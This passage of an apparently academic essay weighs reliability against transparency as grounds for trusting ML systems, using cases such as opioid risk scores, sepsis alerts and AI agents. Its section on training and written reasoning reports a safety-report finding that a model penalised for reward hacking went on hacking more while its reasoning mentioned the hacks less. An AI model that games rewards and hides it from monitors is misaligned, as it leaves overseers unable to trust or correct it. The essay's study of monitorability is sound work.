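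Durán assumes that NarxCare was reliable for everyone else. Its maker reports a precision of 75%, which would mean that one flag in four is wrong, so even by the company's own figure, wrongly flagging a patient isn't a rare error. The true precision may be lower. Wang, Stofer and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring*, built models from the features the company has published and trained them on Californian prescription records and on insurance claims. The models' precision ranged from 1% to 32%. The comparison is imperfect, because the company trained its model to predict deaths from overdose, while these models predicted other outcomes, such as starting treatment for addiction. NarxCare may also use features that the company hasn't disclosed.

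### Durán's replies to Humphreys

Durán traces SIS-errors either to bad luck or to a problem with the reliability indicators. When an indicator stops working because conditions have changed, he recommends suspending the verdict, as with the face-recognition algorithm and the surgical masks. He replies separately to cases of bad luck, incorrect indicators and missing indicators.

A good system can fail at random, for example when electromagnetic interference flips a bit. Durán proposes checking for this by running the algorithm again under similar conditions. If it makes the same terrible error in two independent runs, the error is almost certainly systematic, since a random fault that spoils one run in a million has only a one-in-a-million chance of spoiling the next. If people can reasonably attribute the error to a random fault, they can treat it as "epistemic bad luck" and still consider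 the algorithm reliable.

This is a sensible way to find hardware faults, but most of the worrying errors in machine learning have other causes. Many trained models are deterministic, meaning the same input always gives the same output. Rerunning such a model repeats its mistakes and can show only that the computer was working properly. Other systems choose their outputs partly at random. If one of these gives dangerous advice in 10% of its answers to a certain question, a second run will be harmless nine times out of ten, and people will usually dismiss a stable fault as bad luck.

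Nobody can rerun a rocket launch either. When a reviewer raised this, Durán replied that Ariane 5 was better understood as a case of an incorrect indicator. But the rocket's back-up unit, which ran identical software, provided something close to a rerun. It had failed for the same reason one 72-millisecond cycle before the main unit, so the error was systematic by Durán's test. The Board thought the designers had concentrated too much on random hardware failures, which a back-up can handle, and too little on design errors that both units would share. Even if a random fault had destroyed the rocket, that would have been no excuse, because random faults also count towards a system's failure rate and a space agency has good reason to want fewer of them.

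For incorrect indicators, Durán offers an "anti-defeat clause", under which people may keep relying on an indicator unless a better one is available that would stop them believing the output. For example, someone who trusts the classifier of "criminal" faces because of the facial features it measures should stop trusting it once they can judge it against theories of crime.

Whether Ariane's engineers were entitled to trust the software depends on what "available" means. They had identified seven variables that might cause this kind of error and protected four, leaving the other three unprotected because they thought the values were physically limited or well within the safe range. The Board found no evidence that anyone had checked this against trajectory data, and concluded that a ground test with simulated signals would have exposed the problem. If a better indicator is available only once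 somebody has the test result, the engineers were entitled to trust the software. If it is available whenever somebody could run the test, they weren't, but then hardly anyone who relies on a complex system is, since there is always another test to run. On either reading, the clause is about when people should change their minds, and doing so doesn't make the algorithm more reliable.

People can't compare indicators when they don't know that one is missing, as with the dogs' prescriptions. In such cases Durán relies on social scrutiny, which he thinks may sometimes override the other indicators. He doesn't expect doctors to check every output, since that would defeat the purpose of using an algorithm, but he thinks they should look at a patient's medical history when the algorithm flags the patient for drug misuse.

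That might well have helped Kathryn. But according to Pozzi, doctors who prescribe opioids to flagged patients risk being labelled overprescribers and even losing their licences, so they have a strong incentive not to question the score. Checking only the flags would also miss the opposite error, a low score for someone in danger. If a doctor does find a mistake, the patient's history justifies the doctor's new belief, but the algorithm stays as unreliable as before unless somebody corrects it.

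Durán admits that his conditions probably don't cover every case. He also reasonably asks whether Humphreys is demanding certainty. Anything people rely on often enough, including an excellent doctor, will eventually make a serious mistake. If one such mistake were enough to destroy reliability, almost nothing would be reliable.

### What a clean test can show

If people have to tolerate some serious errors, they need to know how rare those errors are. Suppose a system makes none in n independent test cases. If its true error rate were p, the chance of this would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

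p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits the result to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. *R-BED* (2026) gives the exact number of error-free cases needed for each bound: 29 for 10%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. If the test finds one error, the bound rises to about 4.7/n.

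For 3,000 cases, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of about 2.5 percentage points. A bound of 0.1% is much tighter, but it may still not be tight enough. If hospitals used the system on a million patients a year, an error rate of 0.1% would mean 1,000 serious errors.

Developers need more cases to rule out several kinds of error at once. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) lists seven things that software for reading financial documents must get right, including the amount and the currency. To be 95% confident that all seven error rates are below 0.1%, developers could divide the 5% risk of being wrong equally among them, and would then need about 4,940 cases without an error for each. The test cases also have to resemble the ones the software will meet in use, so 3,000 perfect simulations of Ariane 4 flights would have been no evidence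 that the software could handle Ariane 5.

Kaur also works out how much a single failure should change people's minds. Suppose testers run 520 cases and want to know whether the rate of harmful outputs is 0.1% or 0.05%. A test with no failures is 1.3 times as likely if the lower rate is correct, and a test with one failure is 1.5 times as likely if the higher rate is correct. Neither result is much evidence. If the choice is between 1% and 0.5%, one failure is about seven times as likely if the lower rate is correct, because at 1% the testers should expect about five failures. A single error can therefore refute the claim that a system never fails in a certain way, but it may barely affect a careful estimate of how often the system does.

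These bounds cover only the errors testers are looking for. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) try to estimate the chance of a kind of failure that nobody has seen yet. They start from a method for estimating the chance that the next animal a naturalist sees belongs to a new species. In its simplest form, the method divides the number of species seen exactly once by the number of animals seen. If six kinds of failure each occur exactly once in 1,000 runs of an AI agent, the next run has roughly a 0.6% chance of producing a new kind.

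Developers who check this figure after every run and stop as soon as it looks good tend to stop too early. Li and colleagues derive an upper bound that holds however often developers check it. This partly deals with missing indicators, because developers can estimate how likely a new failure is without knowing what it will be. But a person or an automated judge still has to recognise each failure, and someone who saw only Kathryn's score would have had no reason to think it was wrong. The bound also doesn't measure how much harm the next new failure will do.

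### When to act on an output

Knowing the error rate doesn't settle whether it is low enough. Schmidt and Blatt point out that computational reliabilism doesn't define a threshold for reliability. They say that more than half of the resulting beliefs should be true, but that in many cases people would expect a much higher share.

It is easier to find a threshold for actions. Let p be the probability that a flagged patient has the condition, F the cost of acting on a false alarm and M the cost of failing to act on a real case. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p)F, and not acting has an expected cost of pM. So acting is worthwhile if

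p > F / (F + M)

Suppose giving unnecessary antibiotics to a patient without sepsis does 1 unit of harm, and leaving sepsis untreated does 19. Treatment is then the better choice when the probability of sepsis is above 1/20, or 5%. At the University of Michigan, 13% of the alerts from Epic's second sepsis model were right. Given these harms, a doctor there should act on an alert, even though the belief that the patient has sepsis would be false 87% of the time.

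The threshold is higher when a doctor uses a NarxCare score to refuse opioids to someone in severe pain. If wrongly refusing is as bad as prescribing to someone who will misuse the drugs, the threshold is 50%. The company's reported precision of 75% would be enough, but none of the models that Wang and colleagues built would come close. If the doctor only asks the patient about their other prescriptions, a false alarm might be a twentieth as bad as a miss. The threshold then falls to about 5%, so a flag that is too unreliable to justify refusing opioids could still justify asking.

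Precision is an average over everyone the system flags, so patients who just crossed the cut-off may have a probability below the threshold even if the flagged group as a whole is above it.

### Whether the stakes affect justification

Schmidt and Blatt think that high stakes also make it harder for a belief to be justified, a view called pragmatic encroachment. In the usual example, a man wants to pay in a cheque on a Friday, sees a long queue at the bank and remembers that it opens on Saturdays. If not much depends on the cheque, most people would say he knows the bank will be open tomorrow. If a delay would be disastrous, many would say he doesn't know and ought to check, although his memory is equally good in both cases.

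On this view, a police officer using the bomb-laboratory robot's radiation map needs a more reliable process than someone on a training exercise does to be justified in believing that a room is safe. The officer should also be able to give fuller reasons for thinking the map is reliable.

Epistemic purists reply that the stakes affect only what people should do. The threshold formula fits this reply, since F and M help determine when to act but don't affect p. If entering a contaminated room is 1,000 times as bad as needlessly staying out, the officer should go in only if the room is more than 99.9% likely to be safe. Certifiers would need about 3,000 "safe" readings, all correct, to show that the map is that reliable. On a training exercise, 90% might be plenty. A purist can accept all this and still say that the reading supports the belief equally well in both cases.

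Purists have to accept that the officer might know the room is safe and still be wrong to go in, which sounds odd. But pragmatic encroachment has odd results too. The officer and a colleague watching from a safe distance could have the same training and see the same reading, yet only the colleague would be justified in believing it. Purism also seems closer to process reliabilism, because the stakes don't affect how often a process produces true beliefs. Still, Goldman never said how often is often enough, so a reliabilist could require more reliability when the stakes are higher.

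Both sides can explain why a hospital might drop its sepsis model after one terrible error. The error may have shown that mistakes do more harm than anyone had realised. A purist would say that the model is as reliable as before but no longer worth using, while a defender of pragmatic encroachment could say that it is no longer reliable enough to justify belief.

### Moral justification

Even a system that passes every reliability threshold may not morally justify a decision, as Smart and colleagues at Google argue in *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*. Their example is COMPAS, an algorithm that officials use when deciding which prisoners to release. It scores prisoners on how likely they are to reoffend, measured by rearrest. Smart and colleagues accept that reliability could justify believing such a score, but they think that people should be able to challenge a decision that keeps them in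 prison, and that somebody should have to answer for it. A prisoner can't explain extenuating circumstances to a model, and nobody can hold a model responsible. The score is also a generalisation about a group, so it doesn't explain why a particular prisoner would be rearrested.

They propose a "moral wrapper" of human processes around the model, designed and tested so that people can contest its outputs and hold somebody to account. In Kathryn's case, this would have meant telling her about the score, listening to her explanation and having a way to correct the record. Pozzi says that Kathryn didn't know an automated system was involved. But telling a patient her score does little for her if the person treating her feels unable to depart from it. KFF Health News' *Artificial Intelligence May Influence Whether You Can Get Pain Medication* describes Elizabeth Amirault, who went to an Indiana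 hospital in severe pain. She recalls a nurse practitioner saying, "Your Narx Score is so high, I can't give you any narcotics."

A readable model wouldn't have solved Kathryn's problem, although Smart and colleagues blame the lack of contestability partly on opacity. According to Wang and colleagues, NarxCare's maker has disclosed that the overdose score is a basic logistic regression with inputs such as the number of prescribers. Knowing this would not have given Kathryn anyone to appeal to. An appeal panel with access to her records could have overruled even a completely opaque model.

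A good wrapper should also make the whole process more reliable, because successful appeals correct false beliefs and can reveal causes of error that the developers missed. In this respect it resembles the social scrutiny that Durán recommends, except that the person affected can start it. But a fair appeals process can't make up for a worthless score, since many people the system wrongly flags will never appeal.

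Susienka's *Bearing the Moral Weight* makes the stronger claim that leaving a high-stakes decision to AI can degrade people's dignity, even if the AI always reaches the same conclusions as human experts. The argument concerns people such as judges and doctors, whose roles already give them obligations to those they decide about. If it is right, no test result could make up for the missing human decision. The argument is most plausible for criminal sentencing, where a defendant may have a claim to be heard by another person. It is less plausible for a sepsis alert. A patient would have more to complain about if their doctor ignored an accurate warning in order to decide unaided than if the doctor acted on it.

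## Reliability or transparency as the ground for trust

A doctor who acts on an accurate sepsis warning may have no idea why the model gave it. On the transparency view, the doctor then lacks a justified belief, however good the model's record is. Durán, who rejects this view, defines it roughly as follows. A person S is justified in believing an algorithm's output just in case

a) somebody shows, directly or indirectly, the path through the algorithm that led to the output, and
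b) S has reasons to believe that the algorithm really followed that path.

For the sepsis label, a display might show that a fast heart rate and high blood lactate raised the patient's score. This would meet the first condition. To meet the second, the doctor would need some reason to think the display is accurate.

Neither condition requires the path to be sensible. Someone could prove that the classifier of "criminal" faces responded to the angle between the nose and the mouth, and its outputs would be justified on this definition. Few defenders of transparency would accept that. They presumably mean that the path must also fit what people know about the subject, as it does in one of Durán's own examples. BenevolentAI's knowledge graph shows that baricitinib acts on AAK1 and GAK, two proteins linked to viral infection, and on JAK 1/2, which cells use for signalling. The rival drugs fedratinib,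 sunitinib and erlotinib act only on AAK1. A biologist can compare these links with other research, which makes them a much better reason to believe the output than a record of the computation alone.

### Ways of making a model transparent

Developers can build a model that people can read from the start. Suppose a sepsis model calculates

s = −5 + 2L + 1.5H + T

where L, H and T are 1 if the patient's lactate, heart rate and temperature are high and 0 if they aren't. The probability of sepsis is 1 / (1 + e^(−s)). For a patient with high lactate, a fast heart rate and a normal temperature, s is −1.5 and the probability is about 18%. With normal lactate it would have been about 3%. The doctor can see everything the model did, though not why the weights have these values. The regression that treated asthma as a sign of low risk in pneumonia patients was just as readable.

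The philosopher Kathleen Creel, whom Durán and Pozzi discuss, distinguishes between knowing how an algorithm works as a whole, how the code implements it, and what happened on a particular run, including the hardware and the input data. Someone who knew the formula and the code perfectly could still be misled if the blood analyser sent the lactate level in the wrong units, because only information about that run would reveal the mistake.

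When the model isn't readable, people can try to explain its outputs afterwards. A popular method called LIME makes many altered copies of a case, records the model's output for each copy, and fits a simple model that imitates the original on cases close to the real one. If f is the original model and g the simple one, LIME chooses g to minimise

Σ π(z)·(f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

where z runs over the altered copies, π(z) gives more weight to copies that resemble the real case, and Ω(g) penalises complicated explanations. In an example that both Durán and Durán and Pozzi use, a model predicts that a patient has flu, and LIME reports that sneezing and headache counted for the prediction while the absence of fatigue counted against it.

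Such an explanation may hold only for the patient it was made for. A model might flag patients who have exactly one of two symptoms, headache and fever. If a patient has only a headache, LIME would report that the headache raised the score. If the patient also has a fever, LIME would report that the headache lowered it. Both explanations are correct, but a doctor who concluded from the first that headaches always raise the score would be wrong about every patient with a fever.

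Another method measures how much each input influences an output. Durán and Pozzi describe Datta, Sen and Zick's report on a Mr X, a 23-year-old man from Vietnam with an 11th-grade education who had never married and had $14,000 in capital gains. A classifier labelled him as low-income, although only 2.1% of people with gains above $10,000 had low incomes. The report showed that his marital status, relationship and education influenced the label most, and that his country of origin was not the main reason for it. Durán and Pozzi present this as a case where transparency justifies believing the result. The report does remove the suspicion that the classifier relied mainly on his country of origin, but it doesn't show that Mr X has a low income. To find that out, a reliabilist would ask what proportion of the people like him whom the classifier labels low-income actually have low incomes.

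Researchers can also study a network's internal mechanisms. They might look for a pattern of activity that appears whenever an X-ray shows the shoulders near the top of the image, suppress it, and see whether the diagnosis changes. This comes closer than LIME to tracing the path in Durán's definition, because LIME only feeds inputs to the model and records the outputs. But a mechanism identified this way may be only a small part of what produced the output.

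Finally, many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Anyone can read this reasoning, but it may provide only limited transparency, because the model generates it in much the same way as the answer and it can leave out things that affected the answer.

### The case for looking inside

In a passage that Durán and Pozzi quote, Guidotti and colleagues hope that transparent methods will make it "always possible to know the reasons for a decision". On this view, people who can see how a system works have some reason to believe it works properly.

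Vandenburgh holds that people should trust a model only if they can know its outputs are correct. To know something, a person has to be right for the right reasons, and a reliable model can be right for the wrong ones. Vandenburgh imagines a COVID-19 detector that is very accurate in use but relies partly on the space above the patient's shoulders. So it matters which features a model uses, as well as how often it is right.

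Knowledge is a very strict standard for medicine, but even if we accept it, the argument shows only that the model has to use the right features, not that anyone has to see which ones it uses. Most people recognise their friends' faces without being able to say how, and they still know who their friends are. We could find out whether the model meets Vandenburgh's standard by looking inside it, but we could also test it on X-rays with the shoulders in different places. Vandenburgh also acknowledges that it is usually unclear how the features an explanation highlights contribute to the decision.

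A simpler argument for transparency is that an explanation can describe a single case, while a test score only summarizes many. In the invented results for the sepsis model, 80 of the 150 flagged patients developed sepsis. Suppose that 20 of the 70 false alarms came from slipped sensors that gave absurd readings, such as a heart rate of 400. A doctor who could see what had raised each score would ignore those 20, and the share of correct flags among the remaining 130 would be 62% instead of 53%. Software that rejected impossible readings would do the same without explaining anything, but only for mistakes that somebody had anticipated.

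### Whether transparency is redundant

Ratti and Zuchowski think that transparency is unsuitable for evaluating ML systems, and that even if it were suitable, it would be redundant. Their argument for the second claim goes like this:

1. Transparency is supposed to manage the risks that come with opacity, and with learning associations that no theory supports.
2. A learning ensemble manages those risks while leaving the model as opaque as before.
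3. So transparency is redundant.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow, because one safeguard doesn't make another redundant when neither works every time. If a review of where the data came from catches 70% of shortcuts, and a look at the pixels that most influenced the outputs catches half of the rest, a hospital that used both would miss 15% of shortcuts instead of the 30% it would miss with the review alone.

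Ratti and Zuchowski include explanation tools among the components of a learning ensemble. They think these tools provide only negative support, for example by showing that a diagnosis depended on pixels unrelated to the disease. They write that the tools help with both ensemble-reliability and use-reliability, but their summary table lists the tools only under ensemble-reliability, so it is unclear which criterion the tools are meant to serve.

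On a more charitable reading, Ratti and Zuchowski reject transparency only as a theory of what justifies a belief. They can then use explanation tools as a source of evidence, as long as people can also have justified beliefs without them. That seems right, since a large, representative test can justify believing a model's outputs when nobody knows how it produces them. But the argument then gives no reason to stop looking inside models, or to expect a learning ensemble to work as well without explanation tools as with them.

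### Knowing which differences matter

The second premise is weakest for new settings, as Ratti and Zuchowski's own discussion of distribution shift suggests. They say that if a model recognises COVID-19 from certain symptoms and the virus changes, people can anticipate the problem only if they know that the model uses those symptoms or can connect the parts of the model to what they know about the disease. Both require some knowledge of how the model works.

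Documentation may be enough when a model has a few named inputs. If the developers report that it uses cough, fever and loss of smell, a doctor can see that a new variant might make it less reliable, even without knowing the weights. But if the input is an X-ray, the list of inputs is a list of pixels, which doesn't show whether the model responds to the lungs or to markings on the image.

An invented example shows what an explanation could add. Suppose two kinds of sepsis model both score 90% at one hospital. One kind relies on signs of illness and will also score 90% at a second hospital, while the other relies on a quirk of the first hospital's analyser and will score 60% at the second. If both kinds are equally common, the second hospital should expect 75% from a model whose kind it doesn't know. Now suppose an inspection identifies the kind correctly 80% of the time. The hospital should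 then expect 84% from a model classified as relying on signs of illness and 66% from one classified as relying on the quirk.

Trying the model on 100 local patients would almost always distinguish 90% from 60%, so the second hospital would not need the inspection if it were willing to wait for the results. The inspection would be more useful to a hospital choosing among ten models, or to one that has just replaced its analyser and must decide tonight whether to keep the alerts on.

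### What looking inside has caught

Transparency deserves some credit for uncovering the known failures, but less than people often assume. Poor results on images from other sources showed that something was wrong with the COVID-19 detectors, and maps of influential pixels then helped to identify the problem. Ratti and Zuchowski say that people usually discover shortcuts only after a system has started to misclassify images.

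In the pneumonia project, the asthma rule came from a different, readable model, and the researchers rejected the neural networks without looking inside them. They had learned from the rule a fact about the patients' treatment that would have been a problem for almost any accurate model.

The cancer microbiome study is a difficult case for the redundancy argument. Ratti and Zuchowski treat it partly as a failure on the functional dimension, because many of the microbes the system picked out were unknown in human disease and some came from extreme environments. But an expert could notice this only after finding out which microbes the classifiers relied on, so the functional component, which was supposed to work without transparency, depended on it in this case.

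In all three cases, looking inside a model gave people a reason to distrust it. Explanations are harder to use as grounds for trust, because a model can use sensible features badly. A map that highlights only the lungs doesn't show that the network can tell COVID-19 from another lung disease.

Whether explanations improve a doctor's decisions depends on how much less plausible they look when the system is wrong. Suppose the system is right 90% of the time, and the explanation looks plausible for 95% of the correct outputs. If it also looks plausible for 80% of the wrong ones, a doctor who accepts only outputs with plausible explanations will be right about 91% of the time, barely better than accepting every output. If it looks plausible for only 20% of the wrong ones, the doctor will be right about 98% of the time. In both cases the doctor also rejects 5% of the correct outputs. A trial that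 measured only whether doctors liked the explanations would not distinguish these cases.

### The charge of circularity

Durán objects that using transparency to justify trust is circular. He argues that people who justify the face classifier's outputs by pointing to the functions that produced them are relying on the algorithm to justify its own outputs. He thinks those functions can show something about how robust the algorithm is, but can't justify believing that a man is a criminal.

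This is a good objection to anyone who argues that an output is true because the algorithm computed it. A defender of transparency can argue differently:

1. The model labelled this patient "high risk" mainly because of a high lactate level.
2. Independent research links high lactate to sepsis.
3. So there is some reason to think that the patient is at risk.

The second premise comes from outside the model, so the argument isn't circular. The argument fails for the classifier of "criminal" faces because no independent research links the shape of a man's mouth to crime. Durán partly accepts this in a footnote, saying that a supporter of after-the-fact explanations could use them to show that the network ignored the scientifically relevant aspects of the photos. That would at least be a reason to reject its outputs.

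Evidence of reliability can be circular in a similar way, as when a sepsis alert prompts the orders that researchers then count as signs of infection.

### Who explains the explanation

Durán and Pozzi raise a different problem, which they call transparency regress. To understand an opaque algorithm, researchers often use a second, more readable one, such as the simple model that LIME produces. But the second algorithm may be biased or leave out something important, and a company could design it to favour its own interests. If researchers need a third algorithm to make the second transparent, they will need a fourth for the third, and so on. They could stop at an algorithm simple enough for people to check, but Durán and Pozzi think a long chain would be useless in practice. It would also have to preserve the justification at every link. If each of three links were faithful 90% of the time,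 independently of the others, the whole chain would be faithful only about 73% of the time.

Readable models avoid the regress because they need no second algorithm to explain them. With other models, researchers can stop the regress at the first step by testing the explanation. If, according to LIME, headache raised the score and fatigue made no difference, they can change each symptom in new cases and count how often the score responds as predicted. An explanation method that passes such tests is reliable in the ordinary sense, even if no one has explained how it works.

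This defence of transparency makes it depend on reliability. The second condition in Durán's definition requires reasons to believe that the algorithm followed the path, and the explanation method's record of successful predictions is a good reason. The defence also lets computational reliabilists treat explanations as reliability indicators, alongside test scores and expert criticism.

Durán and Pozzi also argue that a person can be shown how an algorithm reached an output without understanding it. A display might show that a system classified a mole as melanoma because it was asymmetrical and wider than 6 mm. Most patients could read this without understanding why those features matter or knowing whether the classification is correct. But a dermatologist knows that both features are warning signs, so the same display could give them a reason to believe the label.

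### When training changes the written reasoning

Training can make a model's explanations less reliable. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes an unusually clear example from a small training run that wasn't part of any production model. A penalty for reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended) reached the model's written reasoning. The share of hacks that the reasoning failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end. Words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent, while the features of solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common.

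If the number of hacks rose by the same 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start the figures would be:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

A person who only read the reasoning would have thought hacking had fallen by about a tenth, when it had risen by a quarter. Counting suspicious words would have misled them even more. In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the fall in mentions.

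The written reasoning was still worth reading at the end. Suppose that 10% of solutions contained a hack at the start and 12.6% at the end, and that the reasoning never mentioned a hack that hadn't happened. Among solutions whose reasoning mentioned no hack, about 1.2% would have contained one at the start and 5% at the end. That share would have roughly quadrupled, but it would still have been well below the 12.6% for all solutions.

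An assessor can't decide how much weight to give such reasoning without knowing how developers trained the model. Two models could write explanations that look equally frank even though only one had learned to leave things out. So a learning ensemble should record whether training rewarded or penalised the written reasoning, and how often the reasoning mentions behaviour that other evidence has already revealed. These figures also need regular updates. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that help people monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. Monitors often review an agent's actions too, so they don't have to rely on its reasoning alone.

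A mixed position seems best. A hospital can be justified in relying on a model it can't interpret, but it should look inside when this is likely to reveal something its tests would miss. Looking inside may add little for a sepsis model that has been tested on many patients in the ward where it is used. It could add much more if the outcomes in the data depended on treatment, as they did with pneumonia, or if the hospital were about to use the model somewhere new. The explanation method would need its own record of reliability, and the hospital shouldn't overlook a bad test result because the explanation is good.

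### Openness about data and purpose

Ratti and Zuchowski also write that a system's purpose "can and should be made entirely transparent". This is consistent with their rejection of transparency, because the word can mean either seeing how a model computes its outputs or an organisation's willingness to share information about what it has built. Durán and Pozzi set the second meaning aside in a footnote, where they connect it with accountability and outside scrutiny.

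A developer can be open in either way without being open in the other. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, part of an index that scores AI companies on what they disclose, gives Google a point for naming its web crawler and explaining how websites can opt out. This disclosure doesn't explain how a Gemini model answers a question. Conversely, a company could publish every weight in a network and disclose nothing about its training data. Outsiders could check every multiplication but might not learn that all the images of ill patients came from one source and the rest from another.

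The learning ensemble depends heavily on openness about data, tests and purpose. A hospital can't judge whether its own patients fall inside boundaries that the developer keeps secret. So a company can't cite Ratti and Zuchowski's argument as a reason to withhold its test results, even if the argument supports its claim that users don't need to see the weights.

### Contesting, repairing and understanding

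People also want transparency for reasons that have little to do with whether an output is likely to be true. Vandenburgh notes that when an algorithm affects something as important as medical care, people can reasonably expect it to use features relevant to their case, and expect somebody to be accountable. Part of the problem for Kathryn, the patient whose opioid risk score seems to have included her dogs' prescriptions, was that these expectations were not met. A precision figure for the whole system would not have helped her find the mistake. She needed to see which prescriptions the system had counted and what her score would have been without the dogs' drugs.

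That is much less than an explanation of the whole model. Somebody with access could have removed those prescriptions from her record and rerun the model, even if it was completely opaque. For an appeal, a correct list of inputs and the right to have the score recalculated may be more useful than a diagram of the network. Durán and Pozzi worry that transparency gives people the passive role of just trying to understand an explanation, but a patient who can use an explanation to correct her record has a more active role.

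Repairing a model often requires knowing more about it. Developers who know that a COVID-19 detector responds to markers on the X-rays can remove the markers and retrain it, while those who know only that it fails at other hospitals have to guess the cause. With a readable model, they can sometimes change a single weight, as Caruana's team could with the weight for asthma. Even then they need to test the repaired model, because a low weight on a drug that mostly asthma patients take could preserve part of the error.

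Scientists usually want to understand their subject as well as predict it. A trial can show that baricitinib works, but the proposed link to AAK1 also gave researchers questions to investigate, such as whether other drugs that act on the same protein might work against other viruses. If the link turned out to be wrong, baricitinib could still be a good treatment, but researchers would need another explanation for why it works.

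## Language models, agents and proof checkers

Ratti and Zuchowski write that the effect functions of ML systems are "typically predictions or classifications", and they don't discuss language models. A single language model can draft a letter, debug a program and explain a tax form. This makes it hard to say what its original context is, and therefore whether it is ensemble-reliable.

The criteria fit better if we apply them to a product that contains the model. Suppose a hospital uses a language model to draft discharge letters, which tell a patient's family doctor what happened in hospital. The developers write a standing prompt, let the model search the patient's record, and add a program that compares every dose in the draft with the prescription list. The ML system is then the whole product, and its original context is the wards the developers intended it for.

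### What the three dimensions become

Data provenance matters less in defining this product than it did for the sepsis model. Companies rarely disclose everything they trained a language model on, and a complete list would show little about how well the model summarises a patient's record. It is more useful to define the product by the version of the model, the prompt, the tools, the length and language of the records, and who reads the drafts. If the supplier replaces the model with a newer version, the hospital has a different system, even if the product's name stays the same.

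Performance is harder to score because a good letter can take many forms. Developers can count mistakes, such as a wrong dose, a missing allergy or an invented test result, and decide how serious each is.

The product has to define the language model's function, since "writes text" is too vague to test, while "drafts a discharge letter from this record" is specific enough. But a doctor could use the same product for an untested purpose just by asking whether to stop a patient's blood thinner, and it would probably give a fluent answer. The developers therefore have to enforce the limits on use as well as document them, perhaps by making the product refuse other requests, and then test whether it does refuse.

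*Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) applies reliabilism to language models and notes that the generality problem arises again for a whole arrangement of sources and checks. It also separates reliability, which developers can estimate from an accuracy record, from the capacity to correct errors. To measure that capacity, developers need to know how often the checks fix a mistake and how often they interfere when nothing is wrong.

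The difference matters when a model's error rate changes. Suppose two products each send out 0.2% of their letters with a wrong dose. The first has a model that gets 0.2% of letters wrong and no check. The second has a model that gets 4% wrong and a check that catches 95% of those. If an update made both models get 8% wrong, the first product would send out 8% of its letters with a wrong dose and the second only 0.4%, assuming the check still caught 95% of the errors.

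### Measuring agents over repeated runs

A language model can give different answers to the same request, so one successful run may be weak evidence of reliability. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure how consistently an agent succeeds or fails at a task, which they call outcome consistency. If p is the agent's success rate on a task, its score for that task is (2p − 1)². This is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. They then average the scores over all tasks.

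Two invented agents with the same average success rate show why this matters:

| | Succeeds at the same 80% of tasks every time | Has an 80% chance at every task |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 80% | 80% |
| Tasks with five successes in five runs | 80% | 33% |
| Tasks with at least one success in five runs | 80% | 99.97% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 |

A user could learn which tasks to give the consistent agent. The inconsistent agent might fail at any task, but it would be more useful to someone who could run it five times and recognise a success.

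Outcome consistency isn't what reliabilists mean by reliability, because an agent that always fails gets a perfect score. The score is still partly tied to accuracy, since an agent with an average success rate of 90% can't score below 0.64. With only five runs per task, scores are also somewhat inflated, so an agent that succeeded half the time on every task would score 0.2 on average instead of 0.

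Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each model five times on 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. They left out 24 other τ-bench tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them. Accuracy improved much faster than their overall measure of reliability, which improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Outcome consistency was low for all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

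They also reworded the instructions and made some of the tools fail. Most models still performed well with broken tools, but some were sensitive to harmless changes in wording. This makes it harder to state a product's boundaries, because two requests that mean the same thing could get results of different quality.

Newer models were better calibrated, meaning their stated confidence was closer to their actual success rate. On GAIA, though, their confidence did not separate successes from failures noticeably better than older models' did. An agent that reported 70% confidence on every task and succeeded at 70% of them would be perfectly calibrated, but its reports wouldn't help anyone decide which results to check.

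These results came from one scaffold per benchmark. A scaffold is the software that lets a model use tools and take several steps. Rabanser and colleagues accept that another scaffold could produce very different results, which is a further reason to test the product and not just the model. They also leave safety out of their overall score, because an average could hide rare disasters. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds that people should assess whether systems that act on the world can recover from mistakes, and whether the systems' decisions can be audited and constrained.

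An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be a good assistant to someone who reviews its work, but a bad replacement for that person.

### An unreliable generator with a reliable checker

Reliabilism gives its clearest answer when a dependable check can pick out the successes. Suppose a language model proposes proofs of mathematical statements, and a share b of them are correct. All the correct proofs pass the check, and so does a share f of the wrong ones. The probability that an accepted proof is correct is

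b / (b + (1 − b)f)

If 30% of the proposed proofs are correct and 0.1% of the wrong ones pass, this is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.001), or about 99.8%. If 5% of the wrong ones pass, it falls to about 90%. The result also depends on how good the generator is:

| Proposed proofs that are correct | 0.1% of wrong proofs pass | 5% of wrong proofs pass |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 99.8% | 90% |
| 5% | 98.1% | 51% |
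| 0.1% | 50% | 2% |

With the stricter checker, a model that is wrong 95% of the time can still be part of a process that justifies belief. Rejecting some good proofs also does little harm. If the checker accepted only half of the correct proofs in the first case, an accepted proof would still be right about 99.5% of the time.

The bottom row is more worrying, because correct proofs of hard problems may be very rare among the attempts. If the statement is false, no correct proof exists and anything that passes is wrong. If each wrong proof independently has a 0.1% chance of passing, there is a 63% chance that at least one in 1,000 will be accepted.

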